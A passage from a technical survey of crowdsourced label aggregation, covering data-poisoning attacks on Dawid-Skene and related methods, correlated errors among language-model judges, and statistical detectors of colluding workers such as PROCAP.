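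Tahmasebian, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Crowdsourcing Under Data Poisoning Attacks*, found the same reversal when they compared eight inference methods on real labels with artificial malicious workers added. Data poisoning means submitting false data on purpose to corrupt a result. Workers judged whether two product descriptions matched in one dataset, and whether a tweet about a company was positive in the other.

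When the malicious workers were wrong on every task, Dawid-Skene was among the most robust methods. Its accuracy fell to zero once they made up 40 to 50% of the workers, as one would expect if EM had converged to the mirror-image solution, which treats the malicious workers as the truthful ones. When they were wrong only on a targeted subset of tasks and truthful elsewhere, Dawid-Skene kept a high overall accuracy but was among the worst methods on the targeted tasks. Bayesian Classifier Combination, a closely related method that also uses confusion matrices, was among the worst on those tasks too. Both methods began to recover once the targeted share of tasks was large enough, which fits the lower rows of the table above.

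Two other methods held up best on the targeted tasks: a neural network with no explicit rating for each worker, and a version of majority voting that penalises workers on disputed tasks, most heavily when few others gave the same answer. The voting method did worse than most when the malicious workers were wrong everywhere, so a platform that chose its method by one of these tests could do badly on the other.

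The simulated workers gave the true label on every task they did not target. Real colluders would make honest mistakes on those tasks and earn a somewhat lower rating. However, the simulated workers did not need to see anyone else's answers.

### Experiments with better-informed attackers

Miao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Attack under Disguise*, studied how much damage a group of malicious workers could do to Dawid-Skene's results, using three sets of real crowd labels and artificial malicious workers. They assumed a worst case, in which the attacker knew the inference method and every honest label, and chose false labels that would change the results while keeping the malicious workers' ratings high.

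| Dataset | Tasks | Honest workers | Labels per task | Inferred labels changed, with 27% malicious workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiles (genuine or posed) | 2,134 | 64 | 8.3 | nearly 50% |
| Matching products | 8,315 | 176 | 3.0 | no more than 30% |
| Sentiment of tweets | 1,000 | 85 | 20.0 | about 2% at most |

Miao and colleagues also tested malicious workers who answered at random and others who always contradicted the honest consensus. Both types had only a marginal effect on the smile data. Dawid-Skene gave the workers who always disagreed very low ratings, but gave the disguised workers high ratings compared with the honest ones. Even two disguised workers, with 250 labels each, changed more than 10% of the smile labels.

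The sentiment data held up far better than the rest, probably in part because it had 20 labels per task. But the number of labels can't be the whole explanation, because the product data had fewer labels per task than the smile data and still changed less. People may disagree more about whether a smile is genuine, which would leave more tasks close to a tie. That would fit the ten-worker example, in which the colluders first gained ground on tasks where the opening vote was tied.

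These percentages count changed labels, not errors. Tahmasebian and colleagues object that some of the original labels were wrong, so a malicious worker who flips one of those has helped the platform. They therefore measured accuracy against the true labels in their own tests. Malicious workers with full knowledge of the method and the honest answers quickly reduced the accuracy of all eight methods, and the neural network did only slightly better than the others. Tahmasebian and colleagues doubt that an attacker would often know so much.

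Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Black-Box Data Poisoning Attacks on Crowdsourcing*, removed one of these assumptions. Their attacker does not know which inference method the platform uses, so it prepares false labels against a substitute method. They tested eight methods on four datasets. Malicious workers made up 3% to 6% of the crowd, and each labelled half of the tasks.

An attack succeeds on a label if the label was correct before the attack and wrong after it. When the stand-in was Dawid-Skene or a simplified version of it, the average success rate across the eight methods was 26% on a dataset about the order of events, 41% on sentence pairs, 11% on tweets and 55% on matching products. Dawid-Skene is hard to mislead through sheer numbers of false labels, but much easier to mislead through workers it has estimated to be reliable. On the order-of-events data, false labels prepared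 against a majority vote overturned 38% of the vote's own correct labels and none of Dawid-Skene's. Across all four datasets, such labels overturned at most 6% of Dawid-Skene's correct labels, while those prepared against Dawid-Skene itself overturned between 14% and 93%.

Chen, Yang and colleagues also checked whether the malicious workers would pass gold questions, which are tasks whose true label the platform already knows. The malicious workers scored higher than the honest ones on two of the four datasets, with 87% against 80% on tweets and 91% against 79% on products. On the other two they scored about 75% against 84%, which is still good enough to look like an ordinary worker. The researchers conclude that the malicious workers scored higher on average, but that is true of only the tweets and products datasets.

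"Black-box" refers only to the inference method; the attacker in these tests could still see the honest workers' labels. When Chen, Yang and colleagues let the attacker see and label only 30% of the tasks, the success rate fell to between 0.16% and 1.84%. That test used a weighted majority vote and only one to five malicious workers, so it is not directly comparable with the others. It still suggests that the highest success rates depend heavily on access to other workers' labels, which a platform can restrict.

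Methods for combining numerical answers have the same weakness. *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems* (Fang, Sun et al., 2021) tested methods that average workers' numbers and give more weight to workers whose numbers are close to the average. In one dataset, 38 workers rated the sentiment of 700 documents on a scale from -100 to 100. With 10% malicious workers who knew the honest answers, the average error for one method rose to 93.69, nearly half the scale. Splitting the workers into groups and taking the median of the group averages reduced the damage, as did removing workers whose answers had too much influence on the result.

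### Shared mistakes without any collusion

The result of the ten-worker example would be the same if the three workers had never met but shared a habit that made them answer alike, because the arithmetic does not depend on their motives. Language models that label data are a good test of this, because they make many of the same mistakes without coordinating.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate to each other, and compared their answers with the majority opinion of 100 people. On the main dataset, a majority vote of the nine models was right 72.0% of the time, and Dawid-Skene was right 70.7%. If the models had erred independently, with the same individual error patterns and the same mix of easy and hard items, the vote would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items.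 Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

A standard formula converts such overlap into an effective number of independent votes. For $k$ judges whose errors have an average correlation $\rho$,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}.$$

For Kohli's nine models, $\rho$ is 0.391, so they are worth about 2.2 independent votes. The three colluders who report the same coin flips have $\rho = 1$ and are worth one vote, but EM gives them more weight than the seven honest workers combined.

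Dawid-Skene scored only 1.3 points below majority voting here, a far smaller gap than in the ten-worker example, probably because the nine models share their errors fairly widely and no small bloc among them always agrees. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) shows that errors shared by many judges affect the consensus differently from errors concentrated in a small group, and that different filters work best against each. High accuracy does not make judges independent. The most capable models in that study made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent, even when they came from different companies.

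*Dependency Structure Misspecification in Multi-Source Weak Supervision Models* (2021) describes ignoring such dependence as common practice in popular libraries for combining labels and in much of the research. It also warns that adding dependencies to the model can reduce accuracy even when they make sense, so it recommends modelling only a few, chosen carefully. To do that, a platform first has to find out which workers' answers depend on each other.

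## Detecting colluding workers from their shared answers

Two workers who often agree may be colluding, or they may both be good at the job. To tell the difference, a platform can work out how often they would agree if they worked independently, and treat only the excess as suspicious. On tasks with two options, independent workers with accuracies $p_a$ and $p_b$ agree with probability

$$A_{ab} = p_a p_b + (1-p_a)(1-p_b).$$

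For two workers with accuracy 0.7, this is 58%. Suppose they actually agree on 79% of tasks. If they share an answer on a fraction $H$ of tasks and work independently on the rest, then

$$0.79 = H + (1-H)\times 0.58,$$

which gives $H = 0.5$.

The strength of this evidence depends on how many tasks both workers labelled. With 100 shared tasks, the excess of 21 percentage points is over four standard errors, but with ten it is only about 1.3. Two honest workers with accuracy 0.7 agree on at least eight of ten tasks about 14% of the time. A crowd of 39 workers contains 741 pairs, so about 100 honest pairs would agree this often by chance.

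The calculation also needs the workers' accuracies, which the platform usually has to estimate from the same labels. In the ten-worker example, EM rates the three colluders as perfect. Perfect workers always agree, so the colluders' agreement is no higher than expected. With their true accuracy of 0.5, the expected agreement is 50% and $H$ is 1. A detector therefore has to estimate accuracy and collusion together, rather than take the accuracies from a method that assumes the workers are independent.

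### Why shared mistakes say more

The best-known treatment of copying comes from research on websites that publish conflicting facts. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009), in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, compare how probable two sources' answers are if one copies from the other and if neither does. Suppose each source is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, a copier copies each answer with probability $c$, and there are $n$ equally likely wrong answers. Each shared task then multiplies the odds of copying by

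$$1-c+\frac{c}{1-\varepsilon}\ \text{(both right)},\qquad 1-c+\frac{cn}{\varepsilon}\ \text{(same mistake)},\qquad 1-c\ \text{(different answers)}.$$

With an error rate of 20% and a copying rate of 80%, the factors are:

| Answers to one task | Two options | Ten options |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Same mistake | 4.2 | 36.2 |
| Different answers | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Even with two options, two shared mistakes are stronger evidence of copying than fifteen shared right answers. With ten options, one shared mistake is stronger evidence still, because independent workers would seldom pick the same wrong label. In practice, however, some wrong labels are more common than others. If most people mistake a grebe for a duck, two workers who both do so provide little evidence of copying. Dong and colleagues offer an extension that treats common wrong answers as weaker evidence.

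The platform doesn't know which answers are mistakes, so Dong and colleagues alternate between estimating which sources copy and holding a vote in which likely copies count for less. With a copying rate of 80%, three sources that certainly depend on each other and give the same answer have a combined vote of 1 + 0.2 + 0.04 = 1.24. The first vote should already allow for copying, because otherwise a widely copied mistake wins and the copiers then appear to share right answers.

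Dong and colleagues tested this on author lists for 1,263 computer science books from 877 online bookstores, and checked 100 of the books against their covers. Voting got 71% of the lists right. Weighting bookstores by estimated accuracy got 79% right, allowing for copying without the weights got 83%, and doing both got 87%. But in simulations where most sources were copiers, weighting by accuracy without checking for copying did worse than a plain vote, much as EM does in the ten-worker example.

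They also simulated groups trying to plant a false answer among 25 other sources, only five of which were independent. Even 1,000 falsifiers failed to change one answer if they copied their leader on everything else. But four were enough if the leader was always right elsewhere and the others copied only 80% of the time and answered at random otherwise. Planting five false answers this way took more than 700 falsifiers.

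### How PROCAP works

Song and colleagues built a statistical model for labelling tasks based on excess agreement. Their method, PROCAP (Pairwise Recognition Of Collusion with Asymptotic Promise), estimates each worker's accuracy, the probability that each pair colluded, and the true labels.

PROCAP needs a baseline model of how workers behave when they work alone. The simplest baseline gives every worker the same accuracy, and two others are the one-coin model and the Dawid-Skene model with full confusion matrices. For each pair of workers, PROCAP counts how often they gave each combination of labels and calculates the likelihood of those counts. It then multiplies the likelihoods over all pairs. This treats the pairs as independent even though they share workers, but it avoids considering every possible way of dividing the crowd into groups.

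Nobody knows how accurate two workers are when they collude. Giving each pair a confusion matrix for their joint answers would add far too many unknowns, and the data could not determine the matrix for a pair that never colludes. Song and colleagues avoid needing this matrix by grouping all agreements together. When two workers give different labels, they cannot have colluded on that task, so the joint matrix is not needed. When they give the same label, PROCAP uses only the total probability of agreement, $H_{ab} + (1-H_{ab})A_{ab}$, which doesn't depend on the joint matrix either. For given accuracies, the best-fitting $H_{ab}$ is then the solution of the equation at the start of this section, or zero if the pair agrees less than expected.

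The drawback is that PROCAP ignores which label a suspicious pair shared, so it cannot give extra weight to a shared answer that the rest of the crowd rejects. Dong and colleagues' model suggests that such answers are the strongest evidence of collusion.

The same rates of agreement between pairs can also have more than one explanation. In the ten-worker example, the three colluders always agree with each other and agree with each honest worker half the time, while honest workers agree with each other on 58% of tasks. Only the three pairs of colluders are actually colluding, but the same rates would arise if those three workers were always correct and the other seven were guessing, with each of the 21 pairs among the seven colluding on 16% of tasks.

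PROCAP adds a penalty for every $H_{ab}$ above zero, which favours explanations with fewer colluding pairs. This penalty, known as the adaptive LASSO, is heavier for pairs whose first estimate was small. The penalty per unit of $H$ is ten times larger for a pair with a first estimate of 0.05 than for a pair with 0.5, so small estimates tend to shrink to exactly zero. AIC or BIC sets the overall strength of the penalty by balancing the fit against the number of pairs flagged. BIC requires stronger evidence for each pair than AIC unless the pair shares very few tasks.

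Finally, PROCAP infers the true labels. If workers $a$ and $b$ both answered $l$, the pair contributes this factor to the probability that the true label is $k$:

$$(1-H_{ab})\,C_a(k,l)\,C_b(k,l) + \frac{H_{ab}}{K}.$$

When $H_{ab}=1$, the factor is $1/K$ whatever the true label, so the pair's agreement counts for nothing. Song and colleagues describe this as equivalent to removing the duplicated labels, but it removes less than that, because each colluder's label still counts in pairs with everyone outside the group. If $g$ of $m$ workers always collude, and all have the same estimated accuracy, the group keeps the weight of

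$$\frac{g(m-g)}{m-1}$$

honest votes. Three colluders out of ten keep 2.3 votes, and ten out of forty keep 7.7. Removing the duplicates would leave one.

Song and colleagues prove that the probability that PROCAP flags exactly the right pairs approaches one as the number of tasks grows. The proof assumes that the model is correct and its true values are identifiable, meaning that enough data would determine them uniquely.

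### Results with simulated workers

Song and colleagues tested PROCAP in the simulations described earlier, with ten workers who were each right 70% of the time when answering alone. Three or five of them colluded, on half or all of the tasks. Their shared answer was right 70%, 50%, 30% or 0% of the time, to cover both colluders who try to answer correctly and those who deliberately answer wrongly. The researchers varied the number of tasks from 25 to 1,000 and ran each case 100 times.

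PROCAP usually inferred the labels more accurately than majority voting or the same baseline method used without collusion detection. When five workers shared a random answer on every task, majority voting and the ordinary baselines were right about half the time, while PROCAP exceeded 80% accuracy given enough tasks. When the five colluders' shared answer was right 30% of the time, the other methods could fall below 50%, but PROCAP with the one-coin baseline could still reach 80%.

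PROCAP's results depended heavily on the choice of baseline. The one-coin baseline needed many tasks because it has more parameters to estimate. The baseline with one accuracy for everyone worked well when the colluders' shared answers were as good as everyone else's, but did badly when they were much worse, because more data can't correct its false assumption that all workers are equally accurate. With three colluders who were right 30% of the time and colluded on every task, this baseline made PROCAP less accurate than the methods that ignored collusion once the number of tasks was large. When three colluders shared random answers on half the tasks, PROCAP with this baseline became less likely to flag the right pairs at 1,000 tasks.

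PROCAP failed when five colluders gave the wrong answer on every task. Such a group does not break conditional independence, so PROCAP had no dependence to detect. The algorithm starts by assuming that every worker is right 70% of the time, and it settled on a false solution that fits about as well as the true one. Starting from 30% would have given much better labels, but the platform would need to know that most of the crowd was hostile. Song and colleagues consider a group that is always wrong very unlikely. When the same five workers were honest on half of the tasks, PROCAP did fairly well with enough data.

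### Results with real labels

The evidence from real crowds is much weaker. Song and colleagues applied PROCAP to four datasets with two options per task: two sets of bird photographs, a set of tweets, and a set of documents that workers judged for relevance (stage2). None has confirmed colluders. The table gives the share of correct labels when BIC sets the penalty.

| Dataset and average tasks shared per pair | Baseline | Without detection | With PROCAP | Pairs flagged |
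|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bluebird, 108 | One accuracy for all | 0.741 | 0.759 | 446 of 741 |
| | One-coin | 0.583 | 0.583 | 305 |
| | Full matrices | 0.880 | 0.880 | 0 |
| Ducks, 143 | One accuracy for all | 0.683 | 0.738 | 967 of 1,310 |
| | One-coin | 0.588 | 0.575 | 1,300 |
| | Full matrices | 0.600 | 0.604 | 301 |
| Tweets, 10 | One accuracy for all | 0.692 | 0.689 | 494 of 1,005 |
| | One-coin | 0.670 | 0.564 | 740 |
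| | Full matrices | 0.712 | 0.718 | 445 |
| Stage2, 16 | One accuracy for all | 0.830 | 0.830 | 326 of 688 |
| | One-coin | 0.830 | 0.830 | 227 |
| | Full matrices | 0.723 | 0.645 | 198 |

PROCAP improved the labels in four of the twelve cases, made no difference in four and made them worse in four. The largest gain was 5.5 points, on ducks. AIC raised that gain to 6.3 points, with an accuracy of 0.746. The largest loss was 10.6 points, on tweets, where a typical pair of workers shared only ten tasks. On stage2, accuracy fell by nearly eight points with full matrices, although Song and colleagues write that it did not change much.

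The flagged pairs are even harder to believe. On bluebird, PROCAP flagged 60% of all pairs with one baseline and none with another, using the same workers and answers. On ducks, it flagged all but ten of the 1,310 pairs with the one-coin baseline. The likely cause is that some photographs misled almost everyone. The set included geese and grebes, which workers were not supposed to count as ducks. A baseline that treats every photograph as equally hard underestimates how often workers will make the same mistakes, so PROCAP counts the excess agreement as collusion.

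Accuracy on ducks was highest when Song and colleagues also gave the model the frequency of each true label. With full matrices, collusion detection using AIC then raised accuracy from 0.613 to 0.967. They calculated the frequencies from the true labels, which a platform would not have, though it could estimate the frequencies from a sample of checked tasks. The extra information did not help every baseline. With the one-coin baseline, PROCAP's accuracy fell to 0.413, compared with 0.588 for the same baseline without detection.

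In the successful case, BIC gave an accuracy of 0.913 and flagged 878 pairs, two-thirds of all pairs in the crowd. PROCAP seems to have corrected for mistakes that workers happened to share. This correction is useful if the platform only wants better labels, but the flagged pairs would be a very poor basis for withholding pay.

The one real test with known colluders uses product ratings for which 36 people admitted to colluding. Song and colleagues grouped the ten-point ratings into four labels and counted two ratings as the same if they differed by at most one point. With the two more detailed baselines, the flagged pairs roughly matched the groups that had admitted colluding, with some false alarms. They show this result only as a picture, so it is hard to compare with those of other methods.

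### Two simpler detectors

KhudaBukhsh and colleagues had already tested a simpler method on those ratings. It subtracts each product's average rating, leaving only each rater's deviations from the general opinion, so that raters don't look alike just because they agree that a product is good. It then compares every two raters' deviations by cosine similarity, which is 1 when they follow exactly the same pattern, and flags pairs that score above 0.85.

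The method found 94.7% of the colluders, and 85.7% of the people it flagged were colluders. These percentages are consistent with 36 colluders found, two missed and six other people flagged. That would make 38 colluders, but the paper reports 36. Some of the six others may have colluded without admitting it. Replacing each detected group with a single rater who gives the group's average rating reduced the largest distortion of a product's average from 17.9% to 2.9%.

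KhudaBukhsh and colleagues warn that the method suits opinions better than tasks with correct answers, because accurate workers may look like colluders. Chen and colleagues confirmed this on the website labels described earlier, where the method deleted many ordinary answers and made the inferred labels less accurate.

Chen and colleagues' own method looks for workers with identical sets of answers. It infers the labels with any standard method and scores each worker by how often their answers match those labels. It then removes the repeated answers, infers the labels again and recalculates the scores. If the variance of the scores changes by more than 0.028, the method treats the repeats as collusion and deletes them. The idea is that when workers are good, deleting a few identical answers should hardly change the variance.

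In their example, three of five workers give identical answers to ten tasks. The five workers' scores are 1, 1, 1, 0.2 and 0.2 at first, and 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.8 after the removal. The variance falls from 0.154 to 0.038, so the method deletes the repeats and accuracy rises from 60% to 80%. (The paper prints different variances, 0.56 and 0.384, but these do not follow from the scores.)

Chen and colleagues added one artificial colluding group to the bluebird data, which they call "ducks". When colluders made up 40% of the crowd, removing duplicates before a majority vote raised its accuracy from 55.6% to 73.2%. At 70%, accuracy was only 32.4% with or without this step. The artificial colluders suited the method because they submitted the repeated answers it detects. A group that colludes on half its tasks would leave no identical sets to find. The threshold is also a weak point, because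 Chen and colleagues chose 0.028 by trying different values on simulated crowds of nine workers, three of whom colluded, and there is no particular reason why it should suit a crowd of another size. The metric measures how much a group influences the result, not how unlikely its agreement is.

### Modelling hard tasks and whole groups

A detector can mistake shared errors on hard tasks for collusion, and one remedy is to include task difficulty in the model. *Exploiting Worker Correlation for Label Aggregation in Crowdsourcing* (Li, Rubinstein and Cohn, 2019) divides each true label into hidden subtypes and gives every worker a separate reliability on each. Among photographs without a duck, for instance, grebes might form one subtype, which most workers get wrong, and empty ponds another, which nearly everyone gets right. In the model, workers err independently within a subtype, but their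 errors are correlated over the label as a whole. The method had the highest mean accuracy of those compared on 17 real datasets. It can improve the labels without anyone being accused of collusion, but a platform can't use it to identify accounts to investigate.

Another weakness of PROCAP is that it compares workers only in pairs. In *Mining Collective Intelligence in Diverse Groups*, Qi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2013) argue that this misses dependence among larger sets of workers. In the ten-worker example, any two of the seven honest workers agree on 58% of tasks. Any two of seven guessers would agree just as often if all seven shared one guess on 16% of tasks and guessed separately on the rest. Pairwise agreement rates therefore cannot distinguish the guessers from the honest workers, even though all seven honest workers would agree on about 8% of tasks and all seven guessers on about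 17%. Qi and colleagues instead assign workers to hidden groups and estimate how reliable each group is, both overall and on each task. Their method infers the number of groups from the data, so the platform does not have to set it in advance.

Jaffe, Fetaya and colleagues (2015), in *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers*, found a way to recover such groups from pairwise figures by comparing the pairs with one another. Code the two labels as +1 and −1, and let $r_{ab}$ be the covariance between the answers of workers $a$ and $b$. If the two options are equally common and the workers are independent, then

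$$r_{ab} = (2p_a-1)(2p_b-1).$$

Each worker contributes one factor, so for any four independent workers $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$,

$$r_{ab}\,r_{cd} - r_{ad}\,r_{cb} = 0.$$

Dependence breaks this equality. In the ten-worker example, the covariance is 0.16 between two honest workers, 1 between two colluders, and 0 between a colluder and an honest worker. If $a$ and $b$ are colluders and $c$ and $d$ are honest, the left side is 1 × 0.16 − 0 × 0 = 0.16.

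To score a pair, Jaffe and colleagues add up the size of this difference over all choices of the other two workers. With unlimited tasks, each pair of colluders in the example scores 6.72, a colluder and an honest worker score 1.92, and two honest workers score 0.96. The platform can calculate these scores without true labels or accuracy estimates. A clustering algorithm then sorts the workers into groups.

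Jaffe and colleagues assume that the members of a group all follow one hidden source, each making some errors. They first combine the members' answers to estimate the source's answer, and then combine the sources as if each were a single worker. Three colluders who always share an answer therefore get one vote in total, compared with 2.3 under PROCAP.

The tests used computer programs, not human workers. More than 100 programs from different laboratories classified over 100,000 DNA positions in a competition to find cancer mutations. The table gives the error rate, averaged over the two true labels, on three datasets.

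| Method | First dataset | Second dataset | Third dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 2.8% | 4.0% | 4.3% |
| Independence assumed, accuracies estimated | 1.7% | 2.8% | 2.3% |
| Independence assumed, true accuracies supplied | 1.7% | 2.8% | 2.3% |
| Groups modelled | 1.6% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| Best single program | 1.7% | 1.8% | 2.5% |

Supplying the true accuracies made no visible difference, so the gain over the independent model came from allowing for dependence. The best single program still beat every combination on the second dataset, but identifying it required the true labels.

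Crowdsourced labels would be a harder test because many pairs of workers would share few tasks or none. Each program classified the whole dataset, whereas the 2,413 workers on the commercial platform described earlier supplied about six labels per task. The model also puts each worker in one group for the whole dataset, which does not fit someone who colludes on some tasks and works honestly on the rest. Large groups are also difficult to detect. Jaffe and colleagues simulated 20 classifiers and 10,000 items, with one dependent group that grew from one member to ten. Their method stayed close to the best achievable accuracy until the group had six members. Beyond that, it increasingly failed to identify who belonged to the group, and its accuracy fell.

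## How large a colluding group the labels alone can withstand

The detectors described so far look for workers who stand out from an honest crowd. A colluding group stands out less as it grows, and once it makes up half of the crowd, it may be impossible to tell from the labels which half is honest.

### Two accounts of the same answers

Suppose ten workers label a long list of tasks that each have two possible answers, both equally common. Five workers are honest, err independently and are each right 80% of the time. The other five share a list of answers that is right on two-thirds of the tasks. To look less alike, each colluder changes a random 20% of the shared answers before submitting them, which leaves each of them right 60% of the time.

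The platform sees two groups of five workers. Two workers from the same group agree on 68% of tasks, and two from different groups agree on 56%. These rates fit what really happened and the opposite account equally well. In the opposite account, the colluders are honest workers with accuracy 0.8, their shared list is the truth, and the five honest workers are colluding around a false list. Every possible pattern of the ten workers' answers has the same probability under both accounts, so labels on more tasks will never show which account is true.

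The two accounts disagree about the true label on a third of the tasks. A method that uses only the workers' answers cannot adapt its output to whichever account is true, so under one of them it gets at least a sixth of all labels wrong. The usual assumption that the average worker beats chance does not rule out either account, because the average accuracy is 0.7 under both.

In *Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries*, Kleindessner and Awasthi prove that such ties exist even when half of the crowd follows the one-coin model and every worker is right more than half the time. In their example, two solutions fit the agreement rates, and a different half of the crowd is accurate and independent in each.

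The argument applies to a platform only if three premises hold. One is that the platform has only the workers' answers. A platform that also had a few tasks with known labels, or one worker it had good reason to trust, could determine which account is true.

Another premise is that colluders can imitate honest workers by agreeing with each other about as often as honest workers would. Detectors based on excess agreement rely on colluders agreeing more often than that. They often do, for example when they copy each other's labels exactly or all follow the same coin flips, but the colluders in the example needed only a few random changes to pass as honest.

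The last premise is that there are as many colluders as honest workers. Most of the estimators in this section instead assume an honest majority, which lets them choose between the two accounts by treating the larger group as honest. If six of the ten workers colluded in this way, the same rule would treat the colluders as honest.

### Half of the labels on a single task

Colluders who make up less than half of the crowd can still outnumber the honest workers on a particular task, because a platform rarely gets the whole crowd to label each task. Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman (2017), in *Identifying Unreliable and Adversarial Workers in Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, prove a limit that holds even if honest workers never make a mistake. They assume that the colluders can see the honest labels and choose which tasks to answer.

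Suppose that $k$ colluders find a set of tasks whose honest labels all come from at most $k$ workers. For each of those workers, a different colluder labels the same tasks and always gives the opposite answer. Every task in the set then has equal numbers of votes for both labels, from two groups with matching records. A method that distinguishes workers only by their answers cannot determine which group is honest. Whatever labels it gives, at least half of them are wrong in one of the two possible cases.

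The size of that set depends on how the platform assigns tasks. If the same five honest workers label a batch of 500 tasks, five colluders can make all 500 undecidable, even if the platform has thousands of other honest workers. In the worst case, at least 250 labels will then be wrong. If the platform assigns tasks at random across the crowd, any five workers are the only honest labellers of very few tasks, so five colluders can do little damage this way. Random assignment is therefore a useful defence, provided workers cannot pick their own tasks.

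### What agreement rates can reveal

When the colluders are a minority, a platform can try to estimate each worker's accuracy from how often pairs of workers agree. The earlier formula for agreement assumed that a worker is equally accurate on every task. For tasks with two options, Kleindessner and Awasthi use a more general formula that also covers workers who fail on the same tasks.

Let $e_1(x)$ and $e_2(x)$ be the probabilities that two workers are wrong on task $x$. On that task they agree if both are right or both are wrong, which has probability

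$$(1-e_1(x))(1-e_2(x)) + e_1(x)e_2(x) = 1 - e_1(x) - e_2(x) + 2e_1(x)e_2(x).$$

Now average over all tasks, and write $e_1$ and $e_2$ for the workers' overall error rates. The average of the product $e_1(x)e_2(x)$ is $e_1e_2$ plus the covariance of the two error probabilities, so the workers agree with probability

$$1 - e_1 - e_2 + 2e_1e_2 + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}.$$

The covariance is positive if the two workers tend to fail on the same tasks. It is zero if either follows the one-coin model, because that worker's error probability is the same on every task. For two colluders who share a coin flip, both error rates are 0.5 and the covariance is 0.25, so the formula gives an agreement of 1.

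The platform can measure the agreement rates, but it does not know the error rates or the covariances. Ten workers form 45 pairs, which gives 45 equations for 55 unknowns (ten error rates and 45 covariances). Without further assumptions, the equations have many solutions.

If all the covariances are zero, three workers are enough. Write $s=2p-1$ for a worker's skill, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect accuracy, and $A_{12}$ for the rate at which workers 1 and 2 agree. The formula then reduces to $2A_{12}-1=s_1s_2$, and combining the three pairs gives

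$$s_1^2 = \frac{(2A_{12}-1)(2A_{13}-1)}{2A_{23}-1}.$$

*A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing* (2016) builds an estimator from triplets of workers and proves that no method can achieve a lower worst-case error. Ibrahim and colleagues describe a similar result for full confusion matrices. The joint answers of three workers determine the Dawid-Skene model if the workers share enough tasks and no row of any worker's matrix is a linear combination of the others. These results depend on workers' answers being independent given the true label.

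Copying ruins the three-worker estimate. Suppose an honest worker has accuracy 0.8 and the other two submit identical answers with accuracy 0.7. The honest worker agrees with each copy on 62% of tasks, and the copies always agree with each other. For a copy, the formula gives

$$s^2 = \frac{1\times 0.24}{0.24} = 1,$$

which means an accuracy of 1.0. For the honest worker it gives $s^2 = 0.24\times 0.24/1$, so $s=0.24$ and the estimated accuracy is 0.62. The worst two workers come out as perfect, and the best one is marked down to the rate of agreement with them. In effect, the formula has used the copied answers as the answer key, much as EM does in the earlier ten-worker example.

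### Searching for a majority that fits

Kleindessner and Awasthi avoid this trap by checking how many workers a solution can explain. They assume that at least $n/2+2$ of the $n$ workers follow the one-coin model and are right more than half the time. The others may answer in any way that depends only on the task, including sharing every answer. The platform does not need to know which workers are in this majority.

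Under this assumption, exact agreement rates determine every worker's error rate. If two solutions each had a majority of the required size, the majorities would share at least three workers, whose covariances would be zero in both solutions. The three-worker formula would then give those workers the same accuracies in both. Each remaining worker's accuracy follows from how often they agree with one of the three, so the two solutions must be identical.

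The method searches for this solution by trying sets of three workers. For each set, it applies the three-worker formula, then calculates everyone else's accuracy from their agreement with the three, and the covariances that would explain the remaining agreement. It searches for a set for which at least $n/2+2$ workers have plausible accuracies and covariances close to zero.

The ten-worker example from the section on EM has seven honest workers of accuracy 0.7, which just meets the requirement of seven, and three colluders who share a coin flip. If the search starts from the three colluders, it finds EM's false solution, in which the colluders are always right and everyone else is guessing. That solution doesn't explain the agreement among the seven honest workers, so only three workers fit the one-coin model and the method rejects it. If the search starts from three honest workers, it finds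 the true accuracies, and all seven honest workers fit.

Trying every set of three workers would take far too long for a large crowd, since 100 workers form 161,700 sets. But about one random set in eight contains only majority workers, so 35 random sets are enough to include such a set with 99% probability.

The platform still has to choose the labels. Kleindessner and Awasthi suggest a weighted vote that either drops workers who do not fit the one-coin model or keeps all workers and weights each by skill. Dropping the workers who do not fit is safer when colluders share a label that is usually right. In the earlier case of three colluders who are right 80% of the time, skill weights do no better than log-odds weights on the tasks the colluders get wrong, because they still outvote most honest majorities.

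In tests on simulated and real labels, the method clearly outperformed earlier ones when adversaries were present, but its guarantee for limited data is weak. If every agreement rate is accurate to within a small $\beta$, the error in the estimated accuracies is at most a constant times $\beta^{1/4}$. Since $\beta$ is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of shared tasks, halving this bound requires 256 times as many shared tasks.

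On many platforms, pairs of workers share few tasks. On the commercial platform described earlier, an average pair would have shared only about five tasks even if the platform had spread the work evenly. An agreement rate measured on five tasks has a standard error of about 22 percentage points, whereas in the ten-worker example honest pairs agree only eight points more often than an honest worker and a colluder do.

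Honest workers may also deviate from the one-coin model. In the earlier example of easy and hard tasks, workers' errors have a covariance of 0.04 although nobody colludes, and the three-worker formula gives an accuracy of 0.82 when the true value is 0.75. A worker who is more accurate on one true label than the other also violates the one-coin model, though the full Dawid-Skene model allows for this.

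### Discarding extreme estimates

In *Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion*, Ma and Olshevsky (2020) keep the one-coin assumption for honest workers but do not require every pair of workers to share tasks. They also allow more than two options. With $K$ options, they define skill as $s=(Kp-1)/(K-1)$, which is again 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect accuracy.

After a similar adjustment for chance, the agreement between two honest workers is the product of their skills, $s_is_j$. A table of these products has rank one, meaning that a single list of numbers, the workers' skills, determines every entry. The platform can fill in only the entries for pairs of workers who share tasks, and a colluder can make an entire row and column misleading.

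If the other workers' skills were known, each of those workers would give an estimate of worker $i$'s skill, equal to the pair's adjusted agreement divided by the other worker's skill. The method discards up to $F$ of the largest and $F$ of the smallest estimates, averages the rest, and repeats this for all workers until the estimates stop changing. In the ten-worker example, each honest worker has skill 0.4. If the other honest workers' skills are correct, an honest worker gets six estimates of 0.4 from them and three estimates of 0 from the colluders. With $F=3$, the method discards the three zeros and keeps the correct value.

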